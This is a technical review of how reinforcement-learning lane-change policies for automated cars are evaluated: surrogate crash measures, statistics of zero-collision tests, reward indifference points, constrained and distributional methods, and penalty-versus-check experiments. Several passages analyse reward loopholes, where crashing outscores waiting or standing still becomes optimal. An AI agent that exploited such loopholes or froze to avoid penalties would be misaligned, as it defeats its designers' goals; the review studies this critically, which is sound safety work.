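A car closing at 5 m/s from 20 m must brake at 0.63 m/s² to avoid a collision. A car closing at 15 m/s from 60 m has the same time to collision (TTC) but must brake at 1.9 m/s². If its driver takes one second to react, the gap shrinks by 15 m before braking starts, and the required deceleration rises to 2.5 m/s². Like TTC, required deceleration misses the danger when a car follows 2 m behind another at the same speed, because the required value is zero. It also assumes that the vehicle in front will not brake.

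Post-encroachment time (PET) involves no prediction. It is the time between the moment one vehicle leaves a piece of road and the moment another reaches it:

$$\text{PET} = t_{\text{second arrives}} - t_{\text{first leaves}}.$$

If the ego vehicle enters the lane 20 m ahead of a follower travelling at 30 m/s, the follower reaches the spot 0.67 seconds after the ego vehicle's rear bumper has left it. This interval is the post-encroachment time (PET). For cars travelling in the same direction, PET is almost the same as the time gap, so it adds more information at junctions, where paths cross. If the follower brakes hard, it arrives later, which raises the PET and makes the encounter look milder than it was.

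That braking is worth measuring directly. Researchers can record the follower's hardest deceleration in the few seconds after a lane change, and count the changes in which it exceeds a limit $b$:

$$R_{\text{brake}} = \frac{\text{lane changes with } \min a_n(t) < -b}{\text{all lane changes}}.$$

Counting how often following drivers brake hard captures harm to other people that a collision count misses, but a follower may brake for reasons unrelated to the automated car, or swerve instead. In a simulator, the count also depends on the driver model. Drivers simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) overreact to close cut-ins, so the same lane change may count as emergency braking with one model and as a mild disturbance with another.

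### Measuring excessive caution

Each measure of caution depends on someone's judgement of what the car could safely have done.

| Measure | Calculation | Judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe gaps declined | Safe, useful gaps declined ÷ all safe, useful gaps | Which gaps were safe and worth taking |
| Waiting time | Start of the lane change − appearance of the first safe gap | When that gap appeared |
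| Missed exits | Exits missed ÷ exits on the route | Whether traffic left a safe way across |
| Abandonment | Lane changes that a safety check blocked ÷ lane changes proposed | Whether the blocked gaps were really unsafe |
| Speed lost | Reference speed − ego vehicle's mean speed | What speed safe lane changes would have allowed |
| Standing still | Time stopped with a free path ÷ total time | Whether it was safe to move |

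Whether a policy counts as too cautious can depend on the braking limit chosen for the follower. In the MOBIL settings that Mu and colleagues use, this limit is 0.8 m/s² for the automated baseline, 3 m/s² for a "normal" human driver and 5 m/s² for an aggressive one. If the follower is their normal driver, travelling at a desired speed of 20 m/s, and the ego vehicle moves over at 18 m/s, the IDM formula requires a gap of about 52 m under the 0.8 m/s² limit, 27 m under the 3 m/s² limit and 21 m under the 5 m/s² limit. A policy that declines a 30 m gap is therefore correct under the 0.8 m/s² limit but too cautious under the other two.

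A simulator allows a more direct test. Researchers can copy the situation at the moment the car declined a gap, force the lane change in the copy, and see how hard the follower brakes. This replaces an arbitrary gap with an observed outcome, but researchers still have to decide how much braking is acceptable. They also have to record the declined gaps themselves, because SUMO's lane-change output lists the actual and required gaps only for changes that took place.

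When measuring excessive caution, it is better to count the gaps an agent declines than its decisions to decline them, because an agent that decides every half second and drives beside the same gap for ten seconds declines it 20 times. Average waiting times are misleading if they cover only completed lane changes, because they leave out cars that waited but never changed lanes. Missing an exit may be the right decision if the traffic never left enough room.

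A high abandonment rate may mean that the policy proposes reckless lane changes or that the safety check is too strict, and the rate alone doesn't show which. If the check removes unsafe actions before the network chooses, the rate is always zero because the network cannot propose them.

A measure of speed lost to caution should compare the car's speed with the speed that traffic allows, since a car stuck behind slow traffic in every lane is not being cautious. It should also cover only the ego vehicle. Mu and colleagues average speed over all vehicles, and at their lowest penetration rate only three in 24 are automated. If those three drove 4 m/s slower and nobody else changed speed, the average would fall by only 0.5 m/s.

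Standing still is the extreme case of excessive caution. A car that never moves may finish every episode without a collision, but its collision rate per kilometre is undefined because it covers no distance. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe the risk that training gets stuck on a policy of not moving. A simple precaution is to test a car that never changes lanes alongside the learned policy, as Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020) did in *Facilitating connected autonomous vehicle operations using space-weighted information fusion*. A learned policy that is no faster than this baseline gets no speed benefit from changing lanes.

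### What zero collisions can prove

Suppose a policy has the same probability $p$ of a collision in every episode, and the episodes are independent. The probability of $n$ episodes without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

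The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 100 episodes the bound is 2.95%, or about one collision in 34 episodes. A policy that crashes in 1% of episodes would still complete 100 of them without a collision 37% of the time. With ten test episodes, the number Dong and colleagues used to compare their models, the bound for a policy with no collisions is 26%.

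The bound also assumes that the episodes are independent. If the traffic and the policy are both deterministic, rerunning the same starting positions adds no information. Twenty lane changes within one episode are also not 20 independent trials, because they share the same drivers and much of the same traffic. If researchers use the test episodes to pick the best of several trained policies, that policy's clean record on those episodes is partly due to luck.

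### How far a car would have to drive

For distance, the same argument uses the Poisson distribution. If a car crashes $\lambda$ times per kilometre on average, it covers $D$ kilometres without a crash with probability $e^{-\lambda D}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$D = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

The human rate comes from official statistics. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety agency, gives 3,294 billion vehicle miles and 6.18 million police-reported crashes for that year. That is one crash per 858,000 km, but it is the wrong figure for a single car, because a collision between two cars counts once while both cars' distances enter the total. The right figure counts vehicles. According to the National Safety Council, or NSC, a US nonprofit organisation, 10.9 million vehicles were involved in those crashes,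 so the average vehicle had one police-reported crash per 484,000 km. Hence

$$D \approx 3 \times 484{,}000 \text{ km} \approx 1.45 \text{ million km}.$$

NSC estimates that 23.3 million vehicles crashed, counting unreported crashes. Based on that estimate, a car would have to drive about 680,000 km without a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it crashes no more often than the average American vehicle. The required distance is longer if only reported crashes are counted, and a car that crashed once along the way would then have to drive 2.3 million km. The 680,000 km figure is fairer for a simulator that records every bump.

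Measuring death rates requires far more driving. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a press release of 10 November 2026, reports a rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for the first half of 2026. If each death counts as a separate event, a car would need to drive about 470 million km without one. The rate of 1.10 for the whole of 2025, from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), gives about 440 million km.

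These figures cover all roads and all crashes, so they are only a rough standard for lane changes on a motorway. Dong and colleagues cite an estimate that lane changes and related manoeuvres account for about 5% of reported crashes. On that basis, it would take roughly 29 million km of driving to show a human-level rate of lane-change crashes.

Simulated tests are usually much shorter. At their highest penetration rate, Mu and colleagues ran 100 collision-free episodes, each with 12 automated cars driving for 80 seconds. This adds up to about 1,900 km of automated driving. Even if every car's distance counts as independent, the result rules out only crash rates above about one per 620 km.

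More computing could close this gap. Driving 1.45 million km at 100 km/h takes 14,500 hours, but a simulator running 100 times faster than real time would cover that distance in about six days. The result would show a human-level crash rate only if simulated cars crashed about as readily as real ones.

### Simulators that prevent collisions

Some simulators prevent most crashes by design. SUMO's default car-following model is meant to keep the gap at or above the minimum, and according to the manual, a user who wants to force a collision must also switch off safety checks on speed and lane changing. If those checks stay on, a learned policy can request a dangerous lane change and the simulator will block it. The agent then never experiences the crash, so a result of zero collisions reflects the simulator's rules rather than the policy's safety.

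Whether a SUMO simulation produces collisions can depend on its lane-change mode. Hriday, in *Collisions even with collision avoidance?*, a message to SUMO's mailing list, described a run that had a collision in mode 256 but none in mode 512. Mode 256 only stops a car from moving into another one right beside it. Mode 512 also requires enough space ahead and behind to avoid emergency braking. A paper that reports zero collisions without giving the mode omits a possible explanation for the result.

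Vissim, a commercial traffic simulator, has a comparable rule. According to PTV Group's *Editing the driving behavior parameter Lane change behavior*, whether a lane change goes ahead depends partly on the safety distance of the trailing vehicle in the new lane, which Vissim multiplies by a reduction factor during the change. A factor of 0.6, for example, reduces 30 m to 18 m.

Researchers can check for this problem by running a policy that picks lanes at random under the same settings. If it also has no collisions, the learned policy's lack of collisions is not evidence that it drives safely. Switching off the checks gives a more useful collision count. If the checks have to stay on, the number of refused requests is a better measure of the policy than the number of crashes. The same applies to safety checks that researchers add themselves. Mu and colleagues block any lane change with a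 TTC of 2.5 seconds or less to a vehicle in the target lane, and stop two automated cars from taking the same gap, so their result of zero collisions is due to the whole system, not the learned policy alone.

### Do surrogate measures predict crashes?

Surrogate measures are based on the idea that crashes and near misses have the same causes, so a road or driver with more of one will have more of the other. They can only work if they cover the kind of crash in question. Mu and colleagues report that MOBIL's minimum TTC to the leader in the same lane was at least 4.3 seconds at every penetration rate, well above the traditional threshold, yet MOBIL's collision rate reached 2% per episode.

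Ranking two lane-change policies in the same simulated traffic is easier than predicting crashes on real roads, because both policies face the same volume of traffic and near misses are common enough to compare. However, simulated drivers follow rules that largely prevent crashes, whereas many real crashes involve a driver who is distracted, drunk or asleep. A distracted driver's time to collision (TTC) may look safe until shortly before the impact. A policy that produces fewer low TTC values has probably reduced one kind of risk, but estimating the percentage of crashes avoided requires a model that links low TTC values to crashes.

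Some researchers build such a model by fitting a statistical distribution to the most severe near misses and extrapolating to a TTC of zero. This uses far more data than crashes alone provide, but it assumes that a crash is simply a more extreme near miss, which is doubtful if the ego vehicle fails because it never detected the other car.

Surrogates are also less informative when the agent trains on them. Mu and colleagues' reward penalises a TTC below two seconds to the leader in the same lane, and TTC to that leader is also one of their two safety indicators. A good score on that indicator shows that training worked, but it is weak evidence about dangers the reward left out, such as a fast car approaching in the target lane. An independent measure, such as braking forced on the follower, would be more convincing.

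Road tests have their own surrogate, the distance driven per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the automation switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that this measure ignores how difficult the driving was and how serious the outcome would have been without the disengagement. Disengagements often prevent collisions, so a nervous safety driver who takes over often can make a car look worse by this measure and better by distance per collision. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest considering both measures together.

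## What a reward function implies before any training

The numbers in a reward function determine how much crash risk an agent should accept in return for a successful lane change. Anyone who has those numbers can calculate that level of risk by hand before any training, whereas measuring crashes, near misses or declined gaps requires a trained policy and a lot of driving.

### The indifference point

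Suppose the ego vehicle can attempt a lane change that ends in a collision with probability $p$ and otherwise succeeds. It also has a safe alternative worth $V$. If success earns $R_s$ and a collision $R_c$, the two options have the same expected reward when

$$(1-p)R_s + pR_c = V \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p^* = \frac{R_s - V}{R_s - R_c}.$$

This probability $p^*$ is the indifference point. An agent that maximises expected return should attempt the lane change if the risk is below $p^*$, and take the safe alternative if it is above. $p^*$ is the highest risk the agent should accept in one decision, but it does not predict the crash rate, which will be much lower than $p^*$ if nearly every gap is safe.

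Yin and colleagues, for example, published a reward in 2026 for joining a platoon. The car earns 100 for joining in the right place, loses 50 for failing to do so and loses 10,000 for a collision. The discount factor is 0.9 per half-second decision. The calculation below leaves out the smaller penalties and any rewards or penalties after the outcome.

If the only alternative is to fail immediately, then $V = -50$ and

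$$p^* = \frac{100 + 50}{100 + 10{,}000} \approx 1.5\%.$$

The agent should therefore attempt the lane change even if one attempt in 67 ends in a crash. If waiting guarantees a safe join ten decisions later, the alternative is worth $0.9^{10} \times 100 \approx 34.9$, and

$$p^* = \frac{100 - 34.9}{10{,}100} \approx 0.6\%.$$

That is one crash in 155 attempts, accepted to save five seconds. The discount factor has a large effect on this figure, as the accepted risk for different waiting times shows:

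| Safe success comes after | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 5 seconds | 0.64% | 0.09% |
| 20 seconds | 0.98% | 0.33% |

If $\gamma$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and the collision penalty stays the same, the agent accepts only about a seventh as much risk to avoid a five-second wait. Discounting also reduces the weight of distant crashes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a collision 20 seconds away counts for only −148, about three times as much as failing now.

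Smaller terms can also change the accepted risk. Yin and colleagues deduct 100 from the reward for a successful join if the time to collision is below two seconds, which cancels the bonus. The accepted risk for such a join falls to 0.5% if the alternative is immediate failure, and to zero if the alternative is a safe success later.

### Rewards published from 2017 to 2020

Knox and colleagues used this kind of calculation in a review of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for automated driving, and proposed eight sanity checks for reward functions. Four of the checks look for faults: hints about how to drive that may change which policy is best, rankings of outcomes that people would reject, indifference points that allow too much risk, and loopholes that a policy can learn to exploit. The other four look for warning signs: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, a reward tuned by trial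 and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

Knox and colleagues could estimate the return for three outcomes in nine papers: a successful drive, a drive that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher than staying parked. For example, the highway reward of Min, Kim and Huh (2019) subtracted 10 points for a collision and gave one point per time step to a car travelling at 80 km/h. Knox and colleagues assumed 30 steps per second, so a crash cancelled out the reward for a third of a second at that speed. One of the seven came from a racing game, which they say should not be judged by real-world safety standards.

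The other two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash but still allowed a great deal of risk. Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2018) gave 1 for crossing an intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. By the review's estimates, a successful crossing was worth 0.8, a crash −10.1 and waiting until the 20-second limit −1, so

$$p^* = \frac{0.8 + 1}{0.8 + 10.1} \approx 16.5\%.$$

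The crossing was about 20 m long, so this corresponds to one collision every 0.11 km. The strictest of the nine rewards, from Cai, Luo and colleagues (2019), allowed one every 1.02 km. According to Knox and colleagues, that is about 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. They estimated the drunk teenager's rate roughly, by multiplying the crash rate for that age group by 37.

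The comparison is also somewhat unfair to these two rewards, because they applied to trips of 20 and 40 m through difficult places, whereas the human figure covers ordinary driving and counts only police-reported crashes. But these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

The time limit also affects the result. Isele and colleagues used a 60-second limit for scenes with blocked views. If the other numbers stay the same, the penalty for waiting is then 3 points instead of 1, and the accepted risk rises to 35%. A paper that doesn't report its time limit therefore leaves out part of its safety standard. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode.

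### Later audits and newer rewards

Later evidence supports the general criticism more than the kilometre figures. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most of the papers it covered add up terms for safety, progress and comfort, which gives safety no priority. It also found that a fixed collision penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of all the other terms. The only validation method it found was the manual one from Knox and colleagues. It did not calculate indifference points for newer rewards.

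*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates part of the audit. It represents the reward as a small state machine and uses a verification program to check it together with a model of the car. One check is whether other rewards can ever compensate for a collision. If a check fails, the program produces a counterexample, so the designer can correct the reward before training.

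Some recent reward functions still allow a lot of risk. At an intersection for connected automated vehicles, *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and −1 for a collision. For city driving, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The table compares these rewards with a safe alternative worth zero and again omits smaller terms.

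| Reward | Success | Collision | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 100 | −10,000 | 1% |
| *Beyond Safety Filtering* | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, vehicle | 25 | −10 | 71% |
| The same, pedestrian or cyclist | 25 | −15 | 62.5% |

These examples are not a representative sample, and a lenient reward does not always produce a dangerous car. *LA-RL* (2025) uses reward constants of 5 for overtaking and −2 for a collision in its highway system, but a separate safety layer restricts what the car can do. The indifference point describes only the reward, so assessing a system that depends on another layer for safety also requires evidence about that layer.

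### Reward shaping and the cost of changing lanes

Designers often add rewards for behavior that usually goes with good driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane or keeping away from other vehicles. This practice, called reward shaping, gives the agent feedback at every step, whereas a reward for arriving would come only at the end. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. Shaping can help. In the denser traffic of *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), the collision rate was 38.8% with the proposed risk-aware reward, compared with 61.9% and 62.7% with two other rewards. But shaping can also change which policy is best.

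Ng, Harada and Russell described a safe form of shaping in 1999, in work that Knox and colleagues cite. The designer gives each state a score $\Phi(s)$ for how promising it is and adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward at each step. The discounted sum of these terms over an episode is $-\Phi(s_0)$, provided the score is zero at the end. Since this depends only on the starting state, the ranking of policies stays the same.

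A fixed penalty for each lane change does not have this form, because a car that moves left and then back is penalized twice and ends up in the lane where it began. The penalty is meant to prevent needless weaving, but Knox and colleagues point out that it also discourages moving away from a vehicle or pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

The size of this effect depends on the ratio of the two penalties. In the reward from Fang and colleagues described earlier, the penalty is 1 for a lane change and 100 for a collision. Leaving speed aside, moving to a perfectly safe lane increases the expected reward only if staying carries a collision risk above 1%. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) used weights of 0.01 for a lane change and 20 for a collision, which lowers that threshold to about 0.05%. They kept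 the lane-change weight small so that the car would still overtake.

### When standing still is the best policy

A reward can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose driving earns $w$ more per decision than standing still, but carries a collision probability $q$ at a cost of $C$. Driving pays only if

$$w > qC.$$

With $w = 1$ and $C = 100$, the agent should stop if the risk exceeds 1% per decision. Raising $C$ to 10,000 lowers that threshold to 0.01%. Makantasis and colleagues warn that too small a weight on speed can produce a car that crawls or does not move at all.

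A bonus for every step without a collision does not solve this, because a parked car also receives it. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists such bonuses among the rewards in use.

Too much weight on speed has the opposite effect. Makantasis and colleagues chose their weights by trial and error and set the speed penalty to half the squared difference between the car's actual and desired speeds. If speeds are in m/s and the desired speed is 20 m/s, a car that stands still for one second receives a penalty of 200, ten times the collision weight.

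A penalty for waiting can make crashing score higher than staying put. The reward function in Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), which Knox and colleagues examined, deducted 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision. A car stuck behind an obstacle for the full 50-second episode would lose 50 points, while a car that hit the obstacle immediately would lose about 10 and end the episode.

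### Raising the collision penalty

A larger collision penalty is the obvious remedy, since doubling it roughly halves the accepted risk. Knox and colleagues argue that the true reward should reflect the risk people would accept on real roads, regardless of how well the current policy drives.

Suppose a human driver changes lanes once every 5 km. At one reported crash per 484,000 km, with 5% of crashes involving lane changes, that is about one crash in 1.9 million lane changes. Yin and colleagues' collision penalty would have to be about 126 million, instead of 10,000, for an agent to accept no more risk than this to save five seconds. This standard is strict, because drivers would probably accept more risk in a single lane change than they take on average.

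Large penalties cause at least three problems in training. The first is that the agent may stop attempting lane changes before it has learned to drive. Early in training, Yin and colleagues' agents crashed in about 10% of their attempts, far above the indifference points calculated earlier. At that crash rate, an agent gets a higher expected reward by not attempting the lane change, but it cannot improve if it stops trying. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a small collision penalty that grows to its full value as the agent improves.

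A large collision penalty also requires the agent to estimate risk precisely. With a penalty of 10,000, overestimating the collision probability by one percentage point lowers the estimated value of a lane change by 101 points, more than the success bonus, so the agent would decline a safe gap. It needs hundreds of similar attempts to distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 1% risk.

The third problem is unstable learning. A rare reward of −10,000 among values near 100 produces huge errors, which the usual squared loss magnifies. Yin and colleagues instead trained their deep Q-networks with smooth L1 loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. This limits the effect of a single crash on the network, but it can also lead the network to underestimate the risk of a crash.

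For example, a lane change with a 1% collision risk has an expected reward of −1. If the state doesn't show which attempts will crash, the estimate that minimises the smooth L1 loss is 99.99, assuming unscaled rewards and the usual threshold of 1 between small and large errors. The network would then assign the lane change almost the same value as a certain success. An indifference point therefore applies only if the training method estimates the expected return.

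### Setting a limit on risk

A constrained objective separates safety from the rest of the reward. The agent maximises its expected return $J_r$ while keeping an expected cost $J_c$ within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

If each collision adds 1 to an undiscounted cost and ends the episode, a limit of $d = 0.001$ allows one collision per 1,000 episodes. The designer states the accepted risk directly instead of leaving it implicit in a ratio of rewards.

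An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies under a cost budget of 8. The first has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, and the second has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the first policy because its return is higher, but only the second stays within the budget. A penalty of more than $20/7 \approx 2.9$ per unit of cost would also lead to the second policy, but the designer would have to know that number in advance.

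The most common method finds the penalty during training. As *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) describes it, the algorithm solves

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; -J_r(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ works like an adjustable collision penalty that rises while the cost is over budget and falls while it is under. Adjusting the penalty this way can make learning unstable again. In *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), which includes a lane-change scenario for CAVs, a fast-growing multiplier made two such methods oscillate in training. All the models used a single random seed, so the experiment does not show how often this happens.

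A limit on the average cost also allows a few very dangerous lane changes if the other episodes are safe enough. If only collisions count as a cost, the agent gets little information until it crashes. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) instead counts short time headways to the vehicles ahead and behind, in both the current and target lanes, as a cost. This gives more frequent feedback, but the cost measures close driving rather than crashes.

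Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, put the limit into the Q-learning target itself. Their target considers only the actions $S(s')$ that pass a set of rules in the next state:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in S(s')} Q(s', a').$$

Restricting the Q-learning target to safe actions differs from adding a safety check after training. Suppose one route is worth 3 but requires an unsafe action, and blocking that action leaves only an outcome worth 1. Another route is safe and worth 2. An ordinary Q-network chooses the first route and ends up with 1 when the safety check blocks the unsafe action. A network trained with the restricted target learns that the first route is worth only 1, so it chooses the second.

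In simulated lane changes, a constrained DQN was the only method that followed every rule at every step, and it also drove fast. With ordinary Q-learning and a check afterwards, the car stayed in its initial lane in all ten training runs. Every method in the comparison had a safety check when choosing actions, so the experiment mainly concerned the rules on keeping right and limiting lane changes.

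### Learning the whole range of outcomes

An ordinary Q-value is an average, so a small chance of disaster can disappear behind many good outcomes. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns, $Z(s,a)$, and the agent can then choose actions by their worst outcomes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst share $\beta$ of outcomes:

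$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(Z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^\beta F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau,$$

where $F_Z^{-1}(\tau)$ is the return that a fraction $\tau$ of outcomes do not exceed.

Under the platoon-joining reward, a lane change with a 0.5% collision risk has an expected reward of 49.5, so an ordinary agent prefers it to a safe success in five seconds, worth 34.9. An agent that uses CVaR with $\beta = 0.1$ waits, because the worst 10% of the risky lane change's outcomes average −405. When there are two outcomes and the collision risk is below $\beta$, the highest risk this agent accepts is $\beta$ times the risk at which an ordinary agent is indifferent, or about 0.06% here. The designer still has to decide how much risk to accept, but can set it through $\beta$ without enlarging the penalty.

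Designers can also change $\beta$ after training. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (2021) trained one distributional agent on randomly chosen levels of caution and adjusted the level while the agent drove. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) argues that such methods cover too narrow a range of risk preferences. Its method trains on a wider range and chooses a policy for the worst case in that range, which reduced collisions in its tests.

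An agent that compares actions only by the 5% quantile, a single point of the distribution, ignores any crash with a probability below 5%, whereas an agent that uses CVaR takes it into account. In a driving simulator, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) found that choosing by a quantile instead of the mean improved almost every safety measure except collisions with cars. With the quantile, the car entered the opposite lane once every 4.55 km instead of every 1.35 km.

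None of these measures can reveal a danger that is missing from the training data. Li and colleagues therefore train several networks, treat disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar traffic, and make the safety check stricter when it occurs. They tested this at intersections without traffic lights, so its effect on lane changes is unknown.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) train an agent that learns a separate distribution for each objective and considers the objectives in order of priority, instead of adding safety and progress together. A strict order could leave the car stationary, because even a tiny gain in clearance would outweigh any amount of progress. They therefore treat actions as equally safe if their safety differs by no more than a set tolerance, and choose between them by progress.

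## Simulation experiments that set collisions against caution

Designers can make a lane-changing agent safer by penalising dangerous lane changes in the reward, so that it learns to avoid them. They can also add a safety check that blocks any lane change failing a test, such as a minimum time to collision (TTC). According to Krasowski (2024), penalties and limits on average cost achieve safety "in expectation only", so they don't guarantee it in an unfamiliar situation. A check applies to every lane change, but it also blocks some that would have been safe.

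To compare the two methods, researchers have to change only the collision penalty or the safety check, and count missed lane changes as well as crashes. Few experiments fully meet both conditions.

### Two early experiments

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints*, trained a deep Q-network (DQN) to drive 6.9 km laps on a simulated three-lane road with up to 12 other cars. In one version, a check predicted the paths of the ego vehicle and its neighbours before each lane change and cancelled the change if any two paths came too close. They then tested each method for ten laps.

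| Method | Laps without a collision | Lane changes per lap | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices with the check | 6 of 10 | 152.6 | 71.8 km/h |
| Hand-written rules | 6 of 10 | 8.4 | 72.8 km/h |
| DQN | 2 of 10 | 37.4 | 74.3 km/h |
| DQN with the check | 8 of 10 | 8.8 | 75.6 km/h |

The DQN with the check had more clean laps than the plain DQN and was slightly faster. If the two were equally safe, the DQN with the check would have a lead this large in clean laps only about 1% of the time. Its lead over the hand-written rules is much weaker evidence of greater safety, since two equally safe methods would produce a lead that large about 30% of the time.

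Fewer lane changes may explain most of the improvement. The plain DQN had at least eight collisions in 374 lane changes (2.1%), and the DQN with the check had at least two in 88 (2.3%). If every collision happened during a lane change, the check did not help the agent choose safer gaps.

The check assumed that other cars would keep their speed and lane, which may be why it did not prevent every collision. Wang and colleagues write that all four methods used the same low-level corrector. If so, the plain DQN had some protection too, and the comparison does not isolate the check's effect.

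A rule-based baseline in *Automated Lane Change Strategy using Proximal Policy Optimization-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) shows more directly how caution can reduce success. The car had to change lanes in dense traffic before an exit 800 m away. When the rule required a 10 m gap, the car crashed in 7.1% of cases and succeeded in 90.5%. A larger required gap eliminated collisions, but success fell below 70%.

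A fixed minimum gap ignores speed, so if it is long enough to be safe in front of a fast follower, the car will decline many safe gaps in front of slower ones. A rule based on time to collision did slightly better than the 10 m rule, with 6.3% collisions and 92.6% success. The learned policy had 0.5% collisions and 99.2% success, but it used both a penalty for near-collisions and a module that replaced dangerous actions. Ye and colleagues did not test these separately, so their result does not show which one made the policy safer.

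### Joining a platoon with a penalty or a check

Yin and colleagues studied the trade-off between collisions and caution in 2026, using the platoon-joining car with the 15 inputs, six actions and reward described earlier. They simulated a two-lane motorway in SUMO. The outer lane has a speed limit of 100 km/h, and half of its vehicles are automated. The inner lane has a limit of 120 km/h and carries only automated platoons. The simulated human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and LC2013.

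The joining car targets a platoon whose last vehicle is between 150 m behind it and 5 m ahead. The car usually starts ahead of the platoon, so it must slow down, let the platoon pass, pull in behind the last vehicle and speed up again. A separate controller then closes the gap to about 5 m.

Yin and colleagues trained a DQN, a double DQN (DDQN) and a proximal policy optimization (PPO) agent for a million decisions each, or about 139 hours of simulated driving. They tested the agents in traffic of 500 to 2,000 vehicles an hour in each lane. An attempt failed if the car joined in the wrong place or reached the end of the road without joining.

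In the first version, the reward function deducted 100 points for a join with a TTC below two seconds, and 50 points for any decision that kept the car in the outer lane with a TTC below one second to a neighbour there. In the second version, Yin and colleagues removed both penalties and used the same two limits as an external check. When the check blocked a join, the car abandoned the attempt.

With the penalties, PPO joined successfully in more than 97.5% of attempts and crashed in fewer than 1% at every traffic level. DQN and DDQN succeeded in fewer than 90% of attempts whenever the platoon lane carried 2,000 vehicles an hour, mainly because of failed joins. Without either the penalties or the check, these high failure rates disappeared, but most collision rates rose.

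The next table shows the results with the check when the platoon lane carries 2,000 vehicles an hour. Each range covers four traffic levels in the outer lane.

| Agent | Joined | Abandoned | Failed | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 91.6–93.7% | 6.1–8.3% | 0.1–0.2% | 0.0% |
| DDQN | 95.5–97.1% | 2.8–4.3% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.0% |
| PPO | 94.4–96.9% | 2.8–5.2% | 0.3–0.4% | 0.0–0.1% |

For DQN and DDQN in this dense traffic, the check was clearly better than the penalties because it nearly eliminated collisions and led to more successful joins. PPO completed more joins with the penalties but had fewer collisions with the check. Across all the tests with penalties, PPO needed about 10% more decisions per join than the other two agents, which added roughly half a second.

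Yin and colleagues do not report how many joins they tested, so the zeros in the last column give no upper bound on the collision rate. They also do not report results for a policy with both the penalties and the check, the combination a cautious engineer would probably choose.

### Why the check cost less than the penalty

The abandoned attempts give a rough idea of how many joins were dangerous. With the check in place, DDQN abandoned at most 4.3% of its attempts, and according to Yin and colleagues these were mostly joins that would have succeeded with a TTC below two seconds. If the penalties had discouraged only joins of this kind, DDQN should have lost about as many, but more than 10% of its attempts did not succeed. The penalties therefore probably prevented some safe joins as well.

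A likely reason is that the network has to learn where the two-second limit lies, and its inputs include speeds and distances but not the TTC. A join at 2.1 seconds earns 100 points and a join at 1.9 seconds earns nothing, although the network's inputs are almost identical in the two cases. If it cannot distinguish them and both occur equally often, it will value each at about 50 points. The check calculates the TTC from the simulator's exact data, so it treats the two joins differently.

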